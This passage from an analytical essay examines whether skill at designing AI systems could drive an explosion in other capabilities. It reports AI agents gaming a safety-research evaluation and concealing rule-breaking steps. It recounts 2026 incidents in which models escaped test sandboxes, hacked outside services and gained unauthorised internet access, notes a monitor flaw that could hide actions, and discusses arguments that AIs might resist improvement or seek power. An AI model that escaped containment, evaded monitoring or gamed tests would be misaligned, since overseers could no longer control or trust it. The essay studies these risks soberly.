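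Experimental sciences have a more basic bottleneck. Cells take days to grow, drug trials take years, and telescopes are harder to copy than software. Suppose a ten-month project has five months of analysis and five months of experiments, and AI makes the analysis 100 times faster. The analysis now takes about a day and a half, but the experiments still take five months, so the project is only 1.98 times as fast. Even if the analysis took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

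The share of the work that consists of experiments makes an enormous difference:

| Share of project time spent on experiments | Speed-up if everything else is 100 times faster | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | no limit |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Pure mathematics would be in the top row, while testing whether a drug prevents dementia might be in the bottom row. The same improvement in AI could therefore transform one field and barely affect the other, even if the AI knew as much about both.

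These limits assume that the experiments stay the same, but a better scientist would probably change them. If the AI chose experiments more carefully and the ten-month project needed only half as many, it would take 2.55 months and be 3.9 times as fast. If ten laboratories could split the original experiments equally, without waiting for each other's results, it would take 0.55 months and be 18 times as fast. Predictions can also replace some experiments, as AlphaFold's sometimes do when a biologist needs the shape of a protein. How much time a field can save depends on how many of its experiments have to happen in order and how well existing data predict the results of new ones.

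Whether design skill loosely tracks scientific ability depends partly on how we measure that ability. If we measure a system by how many discoveries it could make in a year with a fixed laboratory, its score may level off even as it gets better at AI design, unless it can keep reducing the number of experiments each discovery needs. If the laboratory can grow too, the score can keep rising, but how fast it rises will depend on how quickly people or machines can build laboratories.

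## Which other capabilities could drive an explosion or be carried along by one?

The generalised argument has the same form whatever capability we choose as *G*, so one could object that it proves too much. If the reasoning that predicts an explosion in AI design also predicts one in something that plainly won't explode, it must be flawed.

### A teaching explosion

The superteacher argument, which Chalmers retells, is a parody that copies Good's wording to predict a "teaching explosion", in which teachers train ever better teachers. It shows how little Good's wording establishes. Defining a superteacher doesn't show that anyone can train one, just as defining an ultraintelligent machine doesn't show that anyone can build one. Even if a superteacher existed, it would follow only that she could train someone better than herself, perhaps by a tiny amount. But the parody doesn't reveal a mistake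 in the form of the argument, because if teaching skill met both the takeoff condition and strict tracking, there would be a teaching explosion, absent defeaters.

Chalmers doubted that teaching meets either condition. The best reason to think AI design is different is that a teacher can't redesign the pupil. Pupils all have roughly the same kind of brain, and if that brain can't support more than 1.5 times the skill of today's best teachers, no sequence of teachers will exceed that limit. Each new teacher also has to learn everything from the beginning. A designer of deep-learning systems can change the size and structure of the network as well as what it learns, and can copy the finished system. A teacher who could do all this to her pupils would be designing and training learning systems, so the parody would be the same as the original argument.

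This is a principled difference, but it supports takeoff more than strict tracking. Networks that run on a fixed stock of computers have limits too, and the real difference may be how far below those limits we are. Training a model to GPT-2's level has become 700 times more efficient since 2019, which suggests there was a lot of room for improvement. Teaching a child to read hasn't sped up by anything like as much. But people achieved most of that rise in efficiency, with rapidly growing resources. It doesn't show that a designer who is 10% better produces successors who are 10% better, which is what Chalmers doubted about teachers.

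### Programming and processor speed

In 2010, Chalmers saw some reason to believe that people had reached a takeoff point for programming. This looks better supported now that AI systems can outdo skilled people at some programming tasks, such as speeding up training code. Strict tracking is more doubtful, because the best artificial programmers get their skill from training, and writing the training code is only part of the work of producing them.

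Suppose doubling programming skill raises the programming skill of the best possible successor by only 23%, because building a successor also depends on data, experiments and judgement. If people could build a system with 1.5 times their own programming skill, successive systems would level off at about 1.8 times the human level. Programming therefore makes more sense as one component of skill at designing and training deep-learning systems than as a separate candidate for *G*.

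Processor speed, the basis of Solomonoff's speed explosion, fails strict tracking because Chalmers's definition of *G′* has no time limit. A slow designer with enough time could design the same chip as a fast one, so doubling a designer's speed does not change the fastest chip it could ever create.

We can avoid this by defining *G′* as the fastest processor a system could design in one calendar year. If speed doubles every two years of the designer's own working time, a designer running at human speed can design a processor 1.41 times as fast as itself in that year. A designer running at twice human speed can design one 2 times as fast as itself, and a designer running at four times human speed can design one 4 times as fast as itself. The ratio *G′/G* rises, so speed is strongly self-amplifying under this definition.

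Solomonoff's assumption is less plausible than his arithmetic, because chips have to be manufactured as well as designed. Suppose that the first two-year doubling consists of 18 months of thinking and six months of manufacturing, and that only the thinking speeds up. Ten doublings then take eight years instead of four, and no doubling can take less than six months. Processor clock speeds also largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s, and chips have improved since then mainly by doing more things at once. This lets more artificial designers run in parallel but doesn't make each one much faster. Solomonoff also considered this kind of growth in the number of designers, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion".

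Speed and numbers could matter enormously even if machines never thought better than people. In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what took the Manhattan Project five years with hundreds of geniuses. A team of the same size would have to work about 158 million times as fast to match it. Chalmers thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

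### Better brains and more robots

People might also improve their own minds through drugs, surgery, genetic changes, implants, education or a more sophisticated environment. An enhanced person might then find further enhancements that nobody else could. Chalmers takes this route seriously but suspects it would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion" if the enhanced mind kept a biological core. Biological processing is slow, and the structure of the brain may impose other limits.

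Genetic enhancement is also slow because each generation has to grow up. If a generation takes 25 years and each one is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes 1,225 years. Drugs and implants could work faster because they can improve adults, but researchers would still have to wait to see their effects in living people.

The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in his commentary on Chalmers's paper that human intelligence may already be growing. IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade (the Flynn effect), and culture has developed as well. Chalmers replied that three points per decade gives only about 90 points in 300 years, far short of the gap between a human and a mouse. If the rise were self-amplifying, we would also expect it to speed up as people became better at raising scores, but it has been steady.

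Robots that build robots could multiply without improving. A robot that can build an exact copy of itself, but nothing better, has a *G′* equal to its *G*, so it fails the takeoff condition. But if each robot builds one copy a year, and materials and energy don't run out, a thousand robots become about a million in ten years.

Whether this counts as self-amplification depends on what we treat as the system. If the system is the whole robot population and we measure its yearly output, each year's population can create one with twice that output. The ratio *G′/G* is then always 2, and strict tracking holds even though no individual robot improves. Such growth would be important in itself, and it could also remove obstacles to other kinds of growth, since robots could build the factories, power stations and laboratories that better software can't provide.

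### Loops that need one another

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: by writing better AI software, developing better chip technology or producing more chips. Even if none of these feedback loops could sustain itself alone, they might do so together. This would be a practical case of what Chalmers calls joint self-amplification.

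In a simple model, the amount of work AI can do is the product of its software efficiency, the performance of each chip and the number of chips. Suppose that each time the cumulative work on these doubles, software efficiency rises by 0.6 of a doubling, and chip performance and the number of chips each rise by 0.3. These values are invented, and the one for chip performance is deliberately low, since the history of Moore's law suggests a much higher one. Each value is below 1, so no loop can sustain itself alone.

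When AI does all the work in several loops, their returns add together. The table assumes that everything outside the listed loops stays fixed and that the first doubling of cumulative work takes a year.

| What AI improves | Combined return | Length of each doubling of cumulative work compared with the last | Years until AI can do 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6 | 1.32 | 310 |
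| Software and chip technology | 0.9 | 1.07 | 16 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.3 |

Growth accelerates only in the bottom row, but including chip technology already cuts the wait from three centuries to 16 years. Showing that returns to software research are below 1 therefore rules out a lasting explosion from software alone, but not one that also involves chips.

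The model leaves out delays, which vary widely. A laboratory can use new software almost immediately, but a new chip has to be manufactured and a new factory takes years to build. If factories took four years to build, growth could not follow the bottom row. Software progress would probably speed up first, slow down as its returns diminished, and speed up again when more and better chips arrived.

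These loops also affect how we should measure *G*. A fair comparison of software designers holds computing power fixed. But when AI also designs and makes the chips, the extra computing power is partly a product of the process, so we should count it. Chips that a company buys should count only if the money came from the AI's earnings rather than from investors.

### Cyber attack

An explosion in any of these capabilities would matter mainly because of the other capabilities that rose with it. Chalmers mentions creating weapons, taking over the world and bringing about world peace among the capabilities people care about. He warns that a self-amplifying rise in programming ability might not improve the ability to wage war or make peace. Nobody has a good measure of these abilities, but there is evidence about some narrower ones.

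The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated from METR's data that the equivalent horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months.

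At these rates, the cyber horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year and the software horizon 7.2-fold. Each doubling of the software horizon would accompany an 86% rise in the cyber horizon, which is close to proportional and much more than loose tracking requires. This isn't very surprising, since both kinds of task involve understanding code and a computer can usually check whether an attempt worked.

However, skill at general software tasks is not the same as skill at AI design, and the two horizons may have a common cause, such as larger models. The rates are also uncertain. AISI's estimate of the cyber horizon's doubling time was 8 months in November 2025 and fell by almost half in three months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure its horizon.

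AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The results show that ability is rising rapidly, but not how the models would do against an organisation that was trying to stop them.

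### Persuasion

The evidence that AI can out-persuade people is unusually good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged typed messages with either a human or an AI. In the experiments on political opinions, the AI systems shifted people's agreement with a policy by about 13 percentage points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did. Professional canvassers shifted it by 6.9 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' result.

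The AI also did better with real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

It is less clear that persuasion tracks skill at AI design. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the speed and length of the debaters, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from presenting a lot of information very quickly, and writing quickly doesn't require any talent for designing neural networks.

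Across the human and AI groups, persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. The restrictions cut the number of claims to about a third and reduced the effect by 4.2 points, so each doubling of claims added about 2.6 points. If that relation continued, doubling the AI's effect would take about 1,200 claims, more than anyone could read in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes. Agreement also can't exceed 100%, so persuasion measured this way has a ceiling however good the AI becomes.

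A better designer might find other ways to raise persuasion, through *H′*. The experimenters have kept most of their transcripts private, partly because transcripts paired with data on their effects could help someone train a more persuasive model. But even a much more persuasive model might not have a lasting influence. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable by then, and no effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested them in this way.

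### Research on making AI safe

One might expect safety research to track *G* most closely, because much of it consists of training deep-learning systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

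Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received scores on several tests. The experimenters rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the leading method improved the model's score on an extra test the agents never saw. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

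Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents had the advantage of learning from their results and choosing the best of roughly 150 methods, whereas the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also found that giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve the agents' results.

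This kind of safety research is close to being part of *G* itself, but it depends on tests that already measure the problem. Some of the most important safety problems, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal, have no such tests. A wrong solution to one of these could go unnoticed if it looks right, and a better designer might just produce more convincing wrong solutions.

Even in the measured tasks, the experimenters detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the test, and some concealed a step that broke the rules. These are only the cases that the monitoring system caught. If agents get better at hiding cheating as they become better designers, rising scores won't reliably show that models are becoming safer.

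### Which capability rises first?

The generalised argument doesn't establish the order in which capabilities rise. If *G* loosely tracks both cyber attack and the research needed to defend against it, both eventually pass any level we choose. But they may do so at very different levels of *G*, so people may have to live through a period when one has passed that level and the other hasn't.

Suppose AI becomes able to do serious harm when *G* reaches 10 times our level, and protection becomes adequate when *G* reaches 40 times our level. If *G* doubles every generation, the harmful capability arrives in generation 4 and the protection in generation 6. If *G* rises by 10% per generation, they arrive in generations 25 and 39. Slower growth gives people more time to prepare, but it also lengthens the dangerous period from 2 generations to 14, unless they use the extra time to find protection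 in some other way.

Harmful capabilities may come first, because AI seems to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check success. These include much of cyber attack but not the hardest safety problems. A protective system may also need coordination as well as ability. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would prevent anyone from building others like it until the risks were better understood. Chalmers objected that such a system would be much harder to build than an ordinary one of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, ordinary AI would have reached the next level and made it obsolete. He thought an enormous coordinated project might solve this but doubted it was feasible.

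The order isn't fixed, though, because developers choose what to build. They could put more of their design skill into protection, even if this slowed the growth of *G*, so that protection became adequate when *G* was 8 times our level instead of 40. In cyber security, attackers and defenders can use the same ability, since defenders must find a weakness before they can repair it. AISI reports that defenders have already used recent models to make significant advances in finding weaknesses. The result then depends less on the level of *G* than on who gets the best models first and how quickly defenders make repairs.

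### Ability and power

Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that ability is not the same as power, since a system may be very good at persuading people but have no way to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about their own results. Online platforms control who can send messages, and people have limited attention. For mass persuasion, the number of people who hear a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. If the experimental effects carried over, canvassers who reached twice as many people as the AI would shift opinion slightly more in total.

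Taking over the world raises a deeper problem, because whether a system could do it depends on what everyone else can do. Loose tracking requires every system above some level of *G* to have the capability, but if two rival systems are both above that level, each may prevent the other from taking over. Chalmers notes that unless an AI that surpasses people is the first of its kind, other such systems may be able to control it. Winning a war or an argument also depends on what the opponent can do. Asking whether a system could take over the world as it is today avoids the problem, but by the time anyone builds that system, the world will contain its rivals and predecessors.

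Bales and colleagues describe several ways ability might still lead to power. A system could be very good at the particular tasks that bring power, such as making money, developing military technology or spreading misinformation. They call this "supercapability", and it doesn't require general intelligence. Software is also easy to copy, so a large population of moderately capable systems could have considerable power if they cooperated. Finally, people might give AI systems power because they are useful, as when an army lets software control its drones.

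The best reply to the objection about access is that a system doesn't have to overcome the barriers that keep it from messages, money or weapons if the people who control those barriers remove them. Its power then depends on whether people find AI useful enough to do so, and competition may push them to hand over more than they would like. But people can also refuse, or give a system authority that they can take back, so even a very large rise in ability need not bring a proportionate rise in power.

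An explosion in ability could also give power to people rather than to AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a political contest use the most persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

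## What could stop systems from using the capability?

People who could build a better designer of deep-learning systems may decide not to, and so may the systems themselves. The generalised argument allows for this with the words "absent defeaters". Its premises are about what systems can create, and they support a conclusion about what systems will create only if nothing stops them from using that capacity. Chalmers calls this requirement "manifestation". An explosion also requires self-amplification and correlation, but he is inclined to think that it is more likely to fail at manifestation than at either of these.

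The proof requires manifestation at every generation, so small risks add up. Suppose there is a 2% chance at each generation that something permanently ends the process. If each generation increases *G* by 10%, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, and the chance of completing them all is 37%. If each generation doubles *G*, the rise takes only 7 generations and the chance is 87%. In a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Prinz (2013) notes that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters.

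### Circumstances and motives

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational ones, where someone doesn't want to create better systems or prevents others from doing so. Shrinking gains make a premise of the argument false, so they are not defeaters.

Chalmers could not rule out that a world war or a nanotechnology accident would end technological progress before AI surpassed people, or that AI systems would themselves cause such a disaster. He was less worried about running out of resources. Most feedback loops in nature run down when they use up something such as energy, but he expected foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI above the human level, and he thought those systems would probably find new ones.

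Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, although he found it far from obvious that there would be any. People might lose the wish to build such AI as it came closer, or governments might use law, money or force to prevent it. AI systems might also be disinclined to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they worked out that successors were not in their interests.

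Someone who expects an explosion could reply that one system that greatly values creating better systems would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may well be right, but only if that system is the first to surpass people, because otherwise earlier systems could hold it back.

### Is a shortage of computing power a defeater?

A lack of resources can count as either an unfavourable circumstance or a missing capacity. The choice matters a lot for computing power. Suppose that each 10% gain in design skill takes twice as much computing power as the last. The 49th gain would then take about 280 trillion times as much as the first. If a lack of computing power is only an unfavourable circumstance, design skill can still count as self-amplifying, and the shortage that ends the process after a dozen or so steps is a defeater. The premise can then still hold, but "absent defeaters" assumes more chips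 than anyone could ever make.

Treating every shortage as a missing capacity is no better, because a fire at a chip factory could then make the premise false. Chalmers expects systems to use a capacity only in reasonably favourable circumstances, which suggests a middle course. Normal circumstances can include a supply that grows about as fast as the industry can build. An export ban or a legal limit on the size of data centres is a defeater if it cuts off that supply. If progress stops because the next step needs more than any industry could supply, the capacity was missing.

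A legal limit on computing power would slow the explosion but not prevent it if better software could sustain self-amplification on a fixed stock of computers. Whether software could do this is still an open question.

### Why restraint may not last

Bales and colleagues find little reassurance in either kind of defeater. A disaster severe enough to permanently end progress towards superintelligence would probably itself be a global catastrophe. Companies and governments also have strong commercial and military reasons to build better AI, and to build it first. They conclude that without a global organisation able to enforce a permanent moratorium, both disinclination and prevention are likely to be "local and temporary".

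Chalmers heard the same reasoning when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI from surpassing people, despite the risks of an intelligence explosion, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built such AI first.

Local restraint is weak. If ten developers could each continue the process, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is only 35%. But real decisions are not independent. One frightening accident could make every developer more cautious, and a single developer that went ahead could remove everyone else's reason for waiting. If two or three companies are years ahead of the rest, their restraint alone might delay an explosion by years.

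Bales and colleagues make a good case that restraint will not be permanent, but they leave open how long it might last. Their argument also depends on no global body having the power to enforce a moratorium, and governments could give one that power.

### Would AI systems decline to improve themselves?

Competition between people would matter less if the AI systems resisted doing the work, but the usual expectation is that they won't. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

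Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues the opposite from the same premises. People have reason to worry about highly capable AI because it might have almost any goal, because almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off, and because nobody knows how to control which goals it ends up with. A system that creates a more capable successor faces the same danger from that successor. (Salib says that talk of what AI systems fear or want can be taken as metaphor. It is enough for his argument that they act as if they had such attitudes.)

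A system seems to have an advantage over people because it could copy its own training objective into its successor, but Salib gives two reasons why this might not help. First, the objective might reward a system only for the paper clips it makes itself. A successor with the same objective would get credit only for its own paper clips, so the two would compete for metal. Second, even if both systems shared a single score, they might learn different goals, because systems in training often learn to pursue something that merely went along with the reward. In one experiment, an AI rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them when it had far more than it could use. The first system might likewise have learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor found that casting them was more efficient and learned to value that instead. The successor would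 make more clips, but it would be a failure by the first system's values.

A system that changed its own code instead of building a separate successor would still face the problem, because the changed system might no longer pursue the original goals. Whether a system improves itself then depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognise the risk, and control the improved version's goals.

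| Order in which the abilities appear | What Salib expects |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, control | Improves at first, then stops until it can control the result |
| Improve, control, recognise | Improves without stopping |
| Recognise, improve, control | Waits until it can control the result |
| Recognise, control, improve | Waits until it is able to improve |
| Control first, the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

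He thinks the third row is the most likely because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. A system must recognise the risk before it can solve it, and must understand itself well enough to recognise the risk before it can do advanced AI research on itself. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He also argues that AI systems could jointly resist pressure to improve, because they may cooperate more easily than people do.

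The generalised argument weakens Salib's claim that easier problems usually get solved first, which assumes that general capability can be placed on a single scale. If *G* is only skill at designing and training deep-learning systems, a system could be excellent at *G* and still poor at working out what its successors might do to it. Responding to a similar worry, Salib argues that self-improvement will most likely come from general systems. This may be true, but it brings back an assumption that the restated argument was meant to avoid.

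Some improvements also carry little risk for the system that makes them. The system could run on faster chips, use better tools, or make small changes and test each one. Salib answers that new hardware might require visible projects such as chip factories, which people could stop, and that even a large gain in speed might change a system's goals. These objections don't rule out a long series of modest improvements. If companies are about to replace a system anyway, it may prefer a successor that roughly shares its goals to one that somebody else designed.

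The most serious problem for Salib is that AI systems may not get to decide whether they improve themselves. A contributor to the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* argues that if AI systems become able to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it, and that this has in some ways already started. A reluctant system would have to refuse or secretly do bad work, and its developers would try to train this out of it or use another model. Over several generations, they would tend to keep the systems that cooperate. AI already does a large share of the work on new AI, so reluctance has not been much of an obstacle yet. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which concerns more capable systems with goals of their own, but the prediction depends heavily on his proviso that AI systems get their way.

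### What stopped in 2026

AI companies interrupted parts of their work several times in 2026, mostly because of security failures. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI next stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored this work one job at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued throughout, but the largest planned reinforcement learning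 run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* that this run had restarted on 28 August. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stresses that this was not a pause on all research, training or products.

Anthropic made a similar but less detailed announcement on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

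OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. This pause was the most directly relevant to self-amplification, because it interrupted both the training of better models and the use of existing models to help build them.

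Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision did not stop OpenAI from making a better model. GPT-6.2 Astra became available on 17 November, about seven weeks later, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

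| What stopped | For how long | Did it affect the making of better systems? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | two weeks | yes, in part |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | until 28 August | yes |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments and external cyber evaluations | several weeks | yes, in part |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | yes |
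| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later | no, only release |

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. Even if they had stopped all progress, and every year-long generation had a 25-day delay, a hundredfold rise in steps of 10% would take a little over 52 years instead of 49. The new safeguards may slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, so a fixed stock of computers could do only about 83% as much of this work. That is no reason to expect the gains to shrink from one generation to the next.

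AI also helped end the September pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training. The skill that had caused the alarm therefore helped remove the defeater. The repairs may not have been enough, however. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

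These events fit the prediction that restraint will be local and temporary, but they don't show that competition made it so. OpenAI said it resumed because it had strengthened its security. The events do show that a company will interrupt valuable work, despite competition, after a serious enough incident. In September, OpenAI said it would slow or stop the development of any system it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. A worse incident might lead to a longer pause at more companies.

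### Calls for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader restraint on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, his three steps were to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

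Outside evaluators don't slow anything by themselves, but they could make a slowdown easier to arrange, because a company is more likely to hold back if someone independent can confirm that its rivals are doing the same. Even so, no single company can take either of the two steps that would directly slow the development of better systems.

The US government has shown no wish to restrict AI. In late September, CBS News reported President Trump as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI. A global moratorium would be hard to enforce without the US, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. But the government's refusal could be temporary, since a bad enough accident might change its policy as quickly as the Hugging Face attack changed OpenAI's.

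## Can the argument do without the word intelligence?

The argument that *G* will explode does not depend on whether anyone calls AI designers intelligent. A ban on large data centres would also interrupt the development of better AI designers, whatever they are called. But people who expect an intelligence explosion usually expect abilities in science, persuasion, strategy and much else to rise together, and the word "intelligence" helps make that seem likely.

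### What the proof leaves out

The proof that *G* explodes refers only to amounts of *G*, what each system can create, and whether anything stops it from doing so. If we replaced "skill at designing and training deep-learning systems" with the name of any other capability, every step would still follow from the premises. This is why Bales and colleagues call the word "intelligence" eliminable.

They also remove the word "intelligence" from the argument about danger. That argument depends on supercapability, meaning great skill at the tasks that bring power. A system could have supercapability without being conscious, being a person, or having humanlike beliefs and desires.

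Removing the word "intelligence" answers several objections. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could behave exactly as people do without having a mind or being intelligent. Chalmers responded by stipulating a definition of intelligence based on behaviour alone. The restated argument doesn't need that stipulation, because a machine that builds better designers has the relevant skill even if it understands nothing.

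Nick Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might not care about people. Bales and colleagues report another objection from the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who accept that Bostrom's claim may be true of intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. But they think AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. They argue that a system with that ability would seek ethical coherence and might give up a harmful goal.

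If supercapability is enough to make a system dangerous, this reply is much weaker. A system that is excellent at making weapons and money could do great harm without examining its goals. Bales and colleagues add that people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining theirs.

### Thorstad's conflation charge

In its original form, the proportionality thesis links intelligence to the capacity to design intelligent systems. Thorstad charges that Chalmers conflates the two when he cites how much more Turing designed than an average person could. The thesis needs evidence that more intelligence brings more design ability, but the example starts with a difference in "design capacities". If many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but worse designers, his case even suggests that design ability doesn't always increase with intelligence.

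If *G* is design ability from the start, the charge of conflating intelligence with design ability no longer applies, because the argument doesn't infer one from the other.

The restated argument still needs the evidence Thorstad demands, and the Turing example doesn't provide it. Strict tracking is the claim that better designers can create systems that are proportionately better at designing. The computer Turing designed could not design anything, so his success shows how much a good designer can achieve but not how *G′* rises with *G*. Bales and colleagues sympathise with Thorstad's demand. They think the proportionality thesis is less outlandish than it first appears, but ask why anyone should find it more likely than diminishing returns.

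Dropping intelligence from the argument also changes the value of some older evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution was about the ability to think in general. Nobody knows how the ability to train neural networks changed during human evolution, so his argument has little bearing on this *G*. But Chalmers's reason for thinking that people are far from the upper limit becomes stronger. Evolution never selected for this skill, so it would be even more surprising if people were close to its maximum than if they were close to the maximum for intelligence.

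### One premise for each capability

If general intelligence exists and lies behind both AI design and the other abilities people care about, one premise can link *G* to every *H*. The restated argument loses this shortcut. Each *H* needs its own premise, because evidence that design skill carries over to mathematics doesn't show that it carries over to diplomacy.

Together, these premises make a demanding claim, even if each is very plausible. Suppose that people care about ten capabilities, and that each has a 90% chance of following *G*. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten follow is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If a single common cause determines whether they all follow, the chance can be as high as 90%.

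Many cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a common cause makes all ten follow, and that without it each has an 80% chance of following independently. Each capability then has a 90% chance overall, as before, but the chance that all ten follow is about 55%. The table keeps each capability's overall chance at 90% and varies how much of it comes from a common cause.

| Chance of a common cause | Chance for each capability without one | All ten follow | At least eight follow | None follows |
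|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 35% | 93% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 80% | 55% | 84% | practically 0% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 81% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

A common cause greatly strengthens the claim that everything will explode together, but not the weaker claim that something important will. In the top row, at least one of the ten capabilities almost certainly follows, while in the bottom row there is a 10% chance that none does. So the case for worrying about any one of ten dangerous capabilities is slightly stronger without general intelligence than with it.

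The argument that supercapability is dangerous needs only one link between *G* and *H* if skill at making money, developing weapons or spreading misinformation could bring enough power by itself. If a system would need all three skills, the argument has to establish every link.

The sweeping claim can be even less likely to hold if the ten capabilities compete for the same training than if they are independent. Suppose exactly one falls behind each time, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each would still follow *G* 90% of the time, but all ten would never follow it together.

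A common cause also changes what people can learn from a failure. In the row with an 80% chance of a common cause, if wisdom doesn't follow design skill, that rules out a cause that lifts all ten capabilities, so the chance for each of the other nine falls from 90% to 50%. If the links were independent, it would stay at 90%. Believers in general intelligence can therefore treat progress in one field as evidence about the others, but they should take a clear exception much more seriously than people who judge each capability separately.

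Dropping the word "intelligence" changes what has to be proved. Someone still has to argue either for a common cause or for each link.

### Hanson's betterness explosion

Hutter complained that Chalmers avoids the question of what would be exploding. That is a fair criticism of the general argument, whose conclusion is only that some *G* will explode, but it is less fair when *G* is specified as skill at designing and training deep-learning systems and given a stated measure.

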